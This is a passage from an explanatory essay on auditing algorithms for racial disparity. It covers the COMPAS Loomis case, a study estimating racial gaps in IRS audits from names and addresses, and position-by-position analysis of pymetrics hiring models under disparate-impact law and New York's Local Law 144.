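Eric Loomis brought the main court challenge to COMPAS. Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, maintained that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. A COMPAS assessment in his sentencing report put him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge cited it when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the formula's secrecy kept him from challenging the score's validity and because the score took his sex into account.

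Loomis lost in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), where all seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that a judge may consider COMPAS at sentencing within certain limits. The ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reports that the court found no violation because the sentencing judge had relied on other, independent factors. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) points out that the developer had not designed the score for sentencing.

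The justices did caution, according to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, that ProPublica's analysis and others had raised concerns about how the score's risk factors correlate with race, and that Wisconsin had not calibrated the software for its own population. Sentencing reports that include a COMPAS score must now carry a written warning of its limitations, including the vendor's refusal to disclose how it weighs the factors. A judge who reads the warning still has no idea how far to adjust the score, or in which direction. The law professor Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote in their rejoinder, observes that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does.

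Loomis based his challenge on due process. A defendant who claimed racial discrimination under the equal protection clause would have to prove intent. Title VII does not apply to bail or sentencing, so an impact ratio of 0.63 would not be enough, however statistically significant, and neither would a race curve from a surrogate model.

The real formula would provide only some of the evidence a defendant needs. It would show whether race is an input, which the equation in the vendor's guide suggests it is not, and how much weight the score gives to answers that might act as proxies for race. For example, the questionnaire asks how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. A defendant who objected to that question would still have to show that someone chose it because of its effect on black defendants, and the evidence for that would have to come from the score's designers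 and their records.

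## US tax audits: measuring racial disparity when race is not recorded

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, does not record taxpayers' race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), first issued in January 2023, estimates that the agency nonetheless audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Two of the eight researchers worked for the IRS or the Treasury, and the agency told members of the team how it selects returns for audit, although its policy kept them from publishing the details. The auditors of COMPAS, by contrast, knew each defendant's race but could not see the formula.

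Most of the gap arises among people who claim the earned income tax credit, which supports low- and middle-income workers. The credit is refundable, so the government pays the difference when it exceeds the tax a person owes. In 2014, the study's main year, about 19% of taxpayers claimed it, and a family with three or more children could receive up to $6,143. To claim a child, a taxpayer must be related to the child in one of the specified ways and live with the child for more than half the year. The IRS checks these claims mostly by mail. In about two-thirds of cases it holds back the refund until the audit ends, and a taxpayer who does not reply generally loses the credit.

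A program called the Dependent Database picks about three-quarters of the claimants whom the IRS audits. It applies a set of rules and several risk scores to the return and to other records, such as birth certificates and custody decisions. No human reviews its selections. The IRS keeps the scores secret so that taxpayers cannot tailor their returns to avoid an audit.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

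Missing data on protected groups is a common obstacle in discrimination cases. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reviews 15 legal actions over algorithms and lists missing data among five problems that need more research. Elzayn and colleagues dealt with this problem by using the first name, surname and address on each tax return to estimate the probability that the taxpayer is Black.

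Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black. A taxpayer with that surname lives in a district that holds 2% of all Black residents of the country and 0.5% of all other residents, so a Black person is four times as likely as anyone else to live there. Bayes' rule combines the two facts:

P(Black | surname, district) = (0.30 × 0.02) / (0.30 × 0.02 + 0.70 × 0.005) = 0.0060 / 0.0095 ≈ 0.63

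The address raises the estimate from 30% to 63%. A first name adds one more factor to each product. If the taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the estimate rises to 77%.

Multiplying the factors is correct only if names and addresses are independent among people of the same race, and Elzayn and colleagues think this is probably false. If Black people with distinctively Black names tend to live in mostly Black districts, for example, the calculation partly counts the same information twice. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only addresses, which gave a wider range for the disparity but the same general result.

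The estimates are much more accurate for groups than for individuals. They average 12.2%, which matches the Black share of the population in census figures, but only 4.4% of taxpayers have an estimated probability of being Black of 90% or more. To check the estimates, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register, which records voters' self-reported race. Labelling everyone with a probability above 50% as Black would have missed about a third of the Black taxpayers, and about a third of the people labelled would not have been Black, so the researchers kept the probabilities instead.

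Asking taxpayers their race directly can also leave gaps in the data. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, says in Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts* that response rates fell sharply at some agencies that made the question voluntary. Employers have similar gaps in their hiring data, and European law limits how far auditors may use such data.

### Two estimates that bracket the truth

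Let bᵢ be the estimated probability that taxpayer i is Black, and let Yᵢ be 1 if the IRS audited that taxpayer and 0 otherwise. The study calculates the disparity in two ways. The probabilistic estimator compares weighted averages, so that a taxpayer with a probability of 0.63 counts as 63% of a Black taxpayer and 37% of a non-Black one:

D_p = Σ bᵢYᵢ / Σ bᵢ − Σ (1 − bᵢ)Yᵢ / Σ (1 − bᵢ)

The linear estimator, D_l, is the slope of the straight line that best fits Y against b. It equals the difference in audit rates that the line predicts between people who are certainly Black (b = 1) and people who are certainly not (b = 0).

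A small example shows how each goes wrong. Suppose 1,000 taxpayers live in a district where everyone's estimated probability of being Black is 0.2, and 1,000 live in a poorer district where it is 0.8. In the first district, the IRS audits 3% of Black taxpayers and 1% of the others. In the second, it audits 4% and 2%, because low-income taxpayers are audited more often regardless of race. Overall, the IRS audits 3.8% of Black taxpayers and 1.2% of the others, so the true gap is 2.6 percentage points.

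A researcher who cannot see race knows only that the IRS audited 1.4% of people in the first district and 3.6% in the second. The probabilistic estimator gives a gap of 1.3 percentage points, which is too low because each group's average includes some of the other group's audits. The linear estimator gives 3.7 points, which is too high because it counts the whole difference between the districts as a racial disparity, including the extra point that applies to everyone in the poorer district.

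In general, if B is 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 for anyone else, and D is the true disparity, then in a large sample

D_p = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

D_l = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The true disparity lies between the two estimates if the probabilities are accurate on average and neither covariance is negative. The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, the IRS more often audits those with higher probabilities. If one were positive and the other negative, both estimates would be too high or both too low. Researchers could not detect this from the tax data alone, because the ratio of the two estimates depends only on the race probabilities, not on who was audited.

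In the North Carolina records, both covariances were positive for taxpayers as a whole and for claimants of the credit. Among non-claimants, the second covariance was indistinguishable from zero, so the linear estimate may not be an upper limit for them. When the researchers reweighted the North Carolina sample to resemble the country, the gap based on self-reported race was 1.28 percentage points overall and 2.39 among claimants. Both figures fall within the national ranges the researchers estimated without individual race data.

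A stronger assumption would give a single figure instead of a range. Fisher (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, residence and other recorded characteristics. In a test on North Carolina voters, the method based on this assumption reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The assumption may be less suitable for tax audits, because income affects who gets audited and Elzayn and colleagues cite research that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names tend to be worse off.

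### The disparity among claimants

The study covers about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS selected 780,627 for ordinary audits. In the table, the first figure in each range comes from the probabilistic estimator and the second from the linear one.

| Taxpayers | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, others | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.24% to 1.71% | 0.43% to 0.36% | 0.81 to 1.34 | 2.9 to 4.7 |
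| Claimed the credit | 2.99% to 3.73% | 1.04% to 0.85% | 1.95 to 2.89 | 2.9 to 4.4 |
| Did not claim it | 0.40% to 0.47% | 0.30% to 0.29% | 0.10 to 0.18 | 1.3 to 1.6 |

The four-fifths rule would not flag this disparity. By the lower estimate, 98.8% of Black taxpayers and 99.6% of others are not audited, which is the favourable outcome, so the impact ratio is 0.99.

Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, and the IRS audits claimants of every race more often than other people. In the study's preferred calculation, this difference in claiming explains only about a fifth of the overall gap, while racial differences in audit rates among claimants explain 70% to 73%. Other reasonable calculations put the latter share anywhere from 32% to 83%. Almost all of the gap comes from postal audits. It is especially wide, at more than four percentage points, among unmarried men who claim both the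 credit and a dependent.

### Changing what the model looks for

The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, so differences in underreporting do not fully explain the disparity. The researchers made this comparison using 71,878 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had selected at random and checked almost line by line. Ordinary audits would not have been enough, because they reveal errors only on the returns the IRS chooses to examine.

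The researchers then trained their own selection models on the random audits of claimants. Each was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and is too complex for a person to read. The inputs were largely those available to the IRS and did not include race, sex, age or location. One model predicted how much tax of any kind a claimant had underreported, and another predicted only the amount overclaimed in refundable credits. The researchers ranked returns by each prediction and selected the top 1.45%, the IRS's actual audit rate for claimants. As a benchmark, they also ranked returns by the true amounts.

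| Basis for selection | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 2.99% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True underreporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing what the model predicts reverses the disparity. About 80% of the returns with the largest true overclaims listed a dependent whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, usually a child. The same error appeared on 33% of the returns picked by the model that predicts overclaims, but on 4% of those picked by the model that predicts underreporting of any kind. The random audits found it on about 27% to 31% of Black claimants' returns and 15% to 16% of other claimants' returns. Lower marriage rates among Black Americans may contribute, because the rules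 prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support that child. However, the size of the credit limits overclaims but not hidden income, so the largest underreported sums come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit. These people are disproportionately not Black.

Targeting all underreported tax would also find more money, about $4.1 billion a year compared with $2.3 billion for predicted overclaims. But it would shift audits towards claimants with substantial business income, whose audits cost the IRS about $370 each, compared with $23 for other claimants. The annual cost would rise from about $13 million to $134 million. With a fixed staff, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

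The choice of target explains only part of the disparity. A perfect search for overclaimed credits would produce a gap of about 1.1 points, while the actual gap is at least 1.95. Prediction errors may account for part of the rest. For example, the father's identity is missing from the birth records of 53.6% of children on Black claimants' returns and 36.9% of those on other claimants' returns, which makes it harder for the IRS to confirm that a Black father is related to the child he claims. When the researchers removed six inputs that were distributed very unevenly by race, their credit model performed about as well and its disparity was substantially smaller.

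### What the simulation says about the real system

The random forests were trained on the results of random audits, not on the IRS's own selections, so they are not surrogates for the IRS system. They show that a model without access to race can select Black claimants more or less often than others, depending on what it is trained to predict, even with much the same data and the same number of audits. This result does not depend on what the Dependent Database contains.

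Connecting this result to the actual system requires other evidence. The best comes from public government documents, which describe the program's purpose as finding people who are ineligible for refundable credits. Real audits are also much more strongly associated with predicted overclaims than with predicted underreporting of any kind. The credit model's gap of 1.75 points is also close to the real one. This is the weakest evidence, because a model can reproduce a gap without following the same rule, as a surrogate could with the racial gap in COMPAS scores. Together, the evidence makes a good case that the target contributes to the disparity.

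The simulation cannot identify which inputs drive the real scores. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge this and do not conclude that the IRS could reduce its disparity by dropping the same six inputs. Some of them know how the real selection works, so they are less likely to have chosen a misleading stand-in for it. However, readers cannot check that knowledge, and a plaintiff could not present it in court.

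The main finding did not require reading a model. The target is a policy decision that anyone can understand, and the researchers could vary it even in a model that nobody can follow. A readable version of the real system would have helped explain the remaining disparity, where the question is how the program treats a missing father or a custody record.

### The agency's response

In a September 2023 letter to Congress, Werfel (2023), then the IRS commissioner, wrote that internal work had validated the study's general findings. In a letter that May, he had stressed that the IRS does not consider race when it selects returns. In September he promised to cut postal audits of refundable credits substantially and to publish the results of two pilots of other selection methods. He also reported a change in how the risk scores use information about where children live.

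The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined the selection process in *Tax Enforcement* (2024). It found that some risk scores in the Dependent Database varied by sex and that the IRS had not updated the scores since 2001. It also criticized the IRS for judging its selections by how few audits end without a change to the tax. The IRS counts an audit as a success if the taxpayer never replies, and its research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Because past results guide future plans, the agency may select people who do not answer letters instead of people who have overclaimed. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations.

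The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) followed up in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). It reported that the IRS had introduced a new scoring model and begun a pilot that targets business expenses, partly to explore the study's finding about total underreporting. A second pilot, due to start that fiscal year, would replace the existing rules with a machine-learning model. The IRS now estimates race from names and addresses too, but TIGTA found that the agency had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity.

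Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025) reports that the Trump administration eliminated the Treasury Equity Hub, a small team that worked partly on audit bias, and probably stalled the effort to correct that bias. As of late 2026, the IRS does not appear to have published the pilot results.

The IRS, however, opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. If audit rates fell by the same proportion for Black and other claimants, the gap between them would shrink in percentage points, but the ratio would stay the same. Hood (2026) reports in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that the poorest taxpayers are still among the most likely to be audited. Pressure to police credits is also growing. The improper payment rate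 on refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, according to Cohn (2026) in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*.

### Claims against a federal agency

Evidence like this would be a strong start to a disparate-impact case against a private employer, since it includes a large disparity, a specific policy that contributes to it and a possible alternative. But there is no obvious statute under which to sue the IRS. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers the agency only as an employer. Title VI forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, but it applies to the recipients, not to a federal agency running its own programme. Even against recipients, private plaintiffs have been unable to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001).

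The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds federal agencies through the Fifth Amendment, but a violation requires intent, and awareness of a disparity is not enough to show it. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent means choosing a policy at least partly because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. The IRS's admission in 2023 therefore does not prove intentional discrimination, even if the agency continued to target overclaimed credits afterwards.

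The risk scores that varied by sex raise a different issue, because when a government rule expressly treats men and women differently, a plaintiff does not have to infer intent from its effects, and the government must justify the distinction. GAO found these scores by examining the program, and comparing audit rates could not have shown whether sex was an input. The IRS may no longer use them, since the new model largely replaced the old one.

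A taxpayer might also argue under the Administrative Procedure Act that the choice of target is arbitrary. This claim does not require proof of intent, but the Act generally allows challenges only to final agency action and excludes decisions that the law commits to an agency's discretion. Courts also tend to give agencies wide latitude over whom to investigate, and the Anti-Injunction Act bars most suits that would stop the IRS from assessing or collecting tax.

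TIGTA measures the IRS against a standard of "fair and equitable treatment" from a 1998 statute. The provision it cites requires the IRS to evaluate its employees on that standard every year. Inspectors can enforce this requirement, but it does not obviously give taxpayers a right to sue. A claimant who loses the credit can still go to the Tax Court, but the judge will ordinarily consider whether the claim was valid, not why the IRS picked that return.

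## Pymetrics: a hiring test that passed its audit in aggregate

Private employers, unlike the IRS, can face disparate-impact claims over how they select people. Many large employers have screened applicants with pymetrics, a set of online games whose results go into a machine-learning model. In 2020 the company behind the games, also called pymetrics, paid academics to audit its models, and the models passed. The company's own researchers later analysed real applicants' results and found no disparity that would prompt scrutiny under US law. In May 2026 an independent team analysed such results position by position and found dozens of positions where the models put Black or Asian applicants at a clear disadvantage.

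### From games to recommendations

Applicants play 12 or 16 short games based on psychological experiments. Pymetrics uses one, which involves popping balloons, to measure risk tolerance, and others to measure traits such as processing speed and altruism. The software turns each person's play into numerical features. The version that Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) used 64 features. The model does not receive the applicant's name, race or sex.

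To build a model for a role, pymetrics used three groups of players:

- The "in group" was usually 50 to 100 of the client's current employees in that role, chosen for their good performance.
- The "out group" came from the company's database of past players and stood in for the likely applicants.
- The "bias group" was more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their race and sex, with equal numbers from each category.

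The model learns to tell the in group from the out group. It is a support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary that best separates two sets of examples. In its simplest form, it multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

score = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

An applicant scores high by playing the games as the client's good employees do. This doesn't establish that the applicant would do the job well, since the model has no data on how poor employees play. The score also depends on whom the client already employs. If most of the in group is white, any habit of play that is more common among white people will help the model identify members of the in group.

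Pymetrics tried to prevent this while it built each model. Its software trained models on many combinations of features, tested them on the bias group, and searched for one that predicted well with small differences in pass rates. A data scientist could also see which features were correlated with race or sex and remove them by hand. A model had to satisfy the four-fifths rule on the bias group before it could be used. If no model did, the company went back to the client to reconsider which employees to copy. Pymetrics (2023) promised in a white paper that "we proactively debias each of our algorithms".

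Clients typically saw applicants in three tiers. The top 30% were highly recommended, the next 20% were recommended, and the rest were not. Clients could choose other cutoffs. The 2026 study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, uses a simpler division that the company suggested, counting a score of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 as a recommendation. On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5. An employer was unlikely to look at these applications, since a position attracted about 2,400.

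### The audit that pymetrics paid for

The auditors, from Northeastern University, had far more access to pymetrics' system than anyone has had to COMPAS. They read the source code and internal manuals and received eight of the files in which data scientists build models. One was a blank template and seven came from real clients, but only one of the seven came with its data. The company paid for the audit in full, through a grant to the university, before it saw the findings. The auditors kept the right to publish their findings, except for trade secrets. Four of the eight people who signed the resulting paper worked for pymetrics, although according to the paper they did not write or alter the methods or results.

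Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and did not use race or sex as inputs. They then invented groups of employees, some of them mostly white men, to test whether a prejudiced client could obtain a biased model. Each time, the software either failed to produce a model or produced one that passed. A careless data scientist could still have put an untested model into use, but a second data scientist had to review the work against a checklist of more than 100 questions.

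The auditors found one real weakness in how pymetrics handles missing data. When players skip part of a game, pymetrics fills the gap with the median value for all players. Black players had more gaps than others. In a fuller report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues compared each pair of racial groups on each feature and found a significant difference in 18% to 33% of the comparisons, depending on the statistical test. The overall median may therefore misrepresent how a Black player would have played. For the one client whose data they had, the auditors filled the gaps in six other ways, and the model still passed the four-fifths rule, even if the client took only the top 20% of players.

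The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to limits they set out in detail. They had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule and not to test combined groups such as Black women, reasoning that federal regulators do not treat these as protected categories. (A federal appeals court had recognized discrimination against Black women as a distinct claim in 1980.) They did not ask whether the games measured anything relevant to a job, and they made no claim about models pymetrics had customized for particular clients.

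The most important omission was that the auditors could not directly check whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a given job. They considered this risk tolerable because pymetrics said it retested its models on actual applicants and replaced any that failed. But the audit did not cover that retesting either, so no outsider had checked the step meant to catch failures in all the other steps. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early audits of hiring systems and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing "will not produce accountability on its own".

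### One position at a time

Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues data on 4.2 million applications, including the recommendations themselves. The applications came from 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

They counted a position as showing adverse impact, the usual employment term for disparate impact, if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and its z-score was at least 1.96. Requiring both is a demanding standard, since some courts accept statistical significance alone. The table gives the pooled results for all positions, then the number of positions that showed adverse impact before and after correcting for multiple tests.

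| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact, uncorrected | 75 | 136 | 46 | 17 |
| Adverse impact, corrected | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

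The pooled ratios comfortably pass the four-fifths rule, as the company's researchers had found. But a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions as often as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. Among Black women, a group the first audit left out, 43.8% of applications went to positions with adverse impact against them.

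The 82 positions make up only a tenth of those tested but received a quarter of the applications. They drew about 490 applications each from Black people, compared with at most about 170 each for the others. Large positions are probably overrepresented partly because the same gap is more likely to be statistically significant when there are more applications.

Models that had passed the four-fifths rule likely failed it in use partly because the bias group differed from the actual applicants. The bias group contained players from all over the world in equal racial proportions, whereas the applicants for a job in one city are a particular set of people who chose to apply. As Raghavan and Kim warn, a model may pass in New York and fail in Atlanta. The search for an unbiased model may also have contributed, because software that tries many combinations of features and keeps one that does well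 on the bias group will sometimes keep one that did well by luck. Some of the positions may also have used customized models, or models that pymetrics later retested and withdrew.

### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a finance job and a warehouse job, and 100 people from each of two groups apply for each.

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
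|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Warehouse | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

Each job has a ratio of 0.67 and a z-score of 2.8, so each employer has a disparity to explain. The pooled ratio is 1.0 because group A's disadvantage in finance offsets group B's in the warehouse.

Pooling can also create a disparity that no employer caused. If aⱼ is the share of a group's applications that go to position j, and sⱼ is the group's selection rate there, then the group's pooled rate is

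S = Σ aⱼsⱼ

The result depends on which positions people apply for as well as on how the models treat them. Suppose one position accepts 80% of applicants from each group and another accepts 20%. If group A sends four-fifths of its applications to the harder position and group B sends four-fifths to the easier one, their pooled acceptance rates are 32% and 68%. The ratio is 0.47, even though each position accepted both groups at the same rate.

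Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, said in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that disparities in opposite directions are roughly what the team found. The published counts suggest that such reversals were not the main reason the test passed in aggregate, because the corrected count is 82 positions where the models disadvantaged Black applicants and only four where they disadvantaged white applicants. Dilution by positions without a disparity is probably more important. For example, if the models recommend 60% of both groups at nine of ten equal-sized positions, but 60% of white applicants and 36% of Black applicants at the tenth, the ratio is 0.6 at the tenth position and 0.96 across all ten.

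Grouping positions by occupation reveals little of the problem. Bommasani and colleagues calculated an overall ratio for each broad occupation, and only architecture and engineering fell below 0.8. In computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but one in six of those positions showed adverse impact against them.

The law also favours the narrower test. The federal Guidelines call for evaluating selection job by job, and a plaintiff normally sues an employer over its own hiring, which a vendor's average over 156 employers does not describe. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state had used a written test that Black candidates for promotion failed disproportionately, and then promoted enough of the Black candidates who passed to even out the final result. The Supreme Court held that the balanced total was no defence, because Title VII protects the individuals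 whom the test excluded.

Pymetrics already knew this. Its manual, which Wilson and colleagues quote, instructs staff to calculate the ratios and significance tests separately for each position and location.

### How much the figures can bear

The 10.6% is a share of the positions tested, and most positions were not tested. Bommasani and colleagues included a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 of the 1,746 positions in the analysis of Black applicants. Even when a position meets that minimum, the test can miss a serious gap, because with 30 applicants in each of two groups, selection rates of 60% and 40% give a z of only 1.5.

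Testing hundreds of positions creates the opposite problem. If the models treated everyone alike, chance would still produce a z-score of 1.96 or more against Black applicants at about 2.5% of positions, or 19 out of 772. The number would be somewhat higher here, because the comparison is always with whichever group did best. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It starts from each test's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests, it finds the last one in the ranking that satisfies

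pₖ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. For the hundredth of 772 tests, the limit is about 0.0065 instead of the usual 0.05. The aim is to keep false alarms to about 5% of the accepted results, and it cut the number of positions from 136 to 82.

The uncorrected figure may matter just as much in court. A rejected applicant who sues one employer is testing one position, so the results for the other 771 are irrelevant. But a regulator who searches all the positions and sues over the worst one has tested every position, and the employer would be right to point that out.

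Missing data is a bigger weakness. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics asked for it. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to estimate race and had no names to use for that purpose. They expect their counts to be too low, since missing data keeps positions below the 30-applicant minimum. That expectation is reasonable for the number of positions, but the ratio at any one position could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race scored differently from those who did not.

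The positions are also not all subject to US law. Only 16% of applicants listed the United States as their country, 30% listed another country, and the rest listed none. The most common city was London. Some of the 82 positions may therefore fail an American test that no court would apply to them.

The study also contains no causal evidence about hiring. It records what the models recommended, but not whom the employers interviewed or how they would have chosen without pymetrics. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, overstates the findings when it says that such tools "increase racial bias", because that claim requires a comparison with some other way of hiring. (It also gives 26% as a share of Black applicants, when it is the share of their applications.) For the first step of a Title VII case, however, the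 missing causal evidence matters less than it may seem, because the model produces the recommendations and a plaintiff would mainly have to show that the employer followed them.

Harver, which acquired Pymetrics in 2022, did not respond to a request for comment from Lichtenberg (2026), who covered the study in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*.

Relying on one vendor can also lead to the same people being rejected for every position they apply to. Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, which is more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect if the four decisions were independent. These people have no claim under Title VII unless they can connect the rejections to a protected characteristic.

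### New York's bias audits

New York City requires employers to publish figures of this kind. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The city set enforcement to begin on 5 July 2023, according to CIO Dive, so the pymetrics data predate enforcement.

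The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so results for Black women, for example, are reported separately. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The summary must state how many people the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown. The auditor need not cover age or disability, test for statistical significance, or check whether the tool predicts performance.

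The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. One worked example in the city's rules is a "culture fit" test with an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Another is a résumé-screening tool with a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the applicant numbers in that example give a z of about 2.6, so a court that relied on statistical significance might still find a disparity. A reader of the summary would have to calculate z themselves.

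The résumé example also appears to endorse pooling. In it, a vendor collects data from several employers and gives them to the auditor, who calculates a single set of ratios. Bommasani and colleagues object that this blurs the differences between positions and even between employers. The rules let an employer rely on other employers' data only if it has never used the tool or has also given the auditor its own data. But they expressly allow an employer with three years of statistically significant data to add them to a pool and publish the pooled result. In the two-job example above, both employers could truthfully post a ratio of 1.0.

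Many employers may publish nothing. The rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that believes its recruiters count for more than the software can decide it is exempt, and an outsider who finds no audit on its website cannot tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that calls this "null compliance". Employers also have an incentive not to publish, because a published disparity could help a rejected applicant sue, while the penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, although each day of use counts as a separate violation.

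The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

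These involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that had published nothing. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to find out why so few people complain.

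Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, now that it has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement of the present rules would produce more published audits, but those audits could still be pooled.

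### Naming the features

The researchers found the disparity at the 82 positions without using an interpretable model, but they could not say why it arose. Bana told Smith her "guess" was that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She repeated a friend's observation that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line than to someone who has never missed a meal. She also suspected that the employees the models were based on were not very diverse.

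A readable model would turn the guess about proxies into arithmetic. If the score is a weighted sum, the difference between two groups' average scores splits exactly into one part for each feature:

average score of A − average score of B = Σ wᵢ(x̄ᵢA − x̄ᵢB)

Here x̄ᵢA is group A's average on feature i. The invented model below has three features.

| Feature | Weight | Average of A minus average of B | Contribution to the gap |
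|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking with balloons | 0.6 | −0.30 | −0.18 |
| Processing speed | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Altruism | 0.2 | +0.10 | +0.02 |

Group A scores 0.18 lower on average, and the balloon game accounts for the whole difference because the other two features cancel out. Explaining the difference requires both the weights, which show whether risk-taking affects the score, and the group averages, which show which groups take fewer risks.

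The balloon game alone produces 13 features, so in a real model its effect might be spread over many small weights and become obvious only when someone adds up the weights for each game. Removing the balloon game might not remove the disparity, because a retrained model could get much the same information from another game. An auditor would have to retrain the model without the balloon game and measure the selection rates again.

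Pymetrics could have done all this. Wilson and colleagues describe its models as interpretable and say that they therefore did not need surrogates. The models are interpretable to someone inside the company if they are weighted sums, but the paper does not specify whether they are. Applicants, employers and courts saw only a recommendation. At the company's request, the auditors redacted the section of their longer report on how pymetrics trains its models.

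A surrogate might have worked unusually well here. The COMPAS auditors lacked most of the questionnaire, but Bommasani and colleagues describe data that include both the game features and the scores. A pymetrics model always gives the same score for the same features, so a surrogate with all the features would have every input that determines the score. Its fidelity could be very high, particularly if the original is a weighted sum, and the employer would find it hard to argue that a condition in the surrogate was absent from the original.

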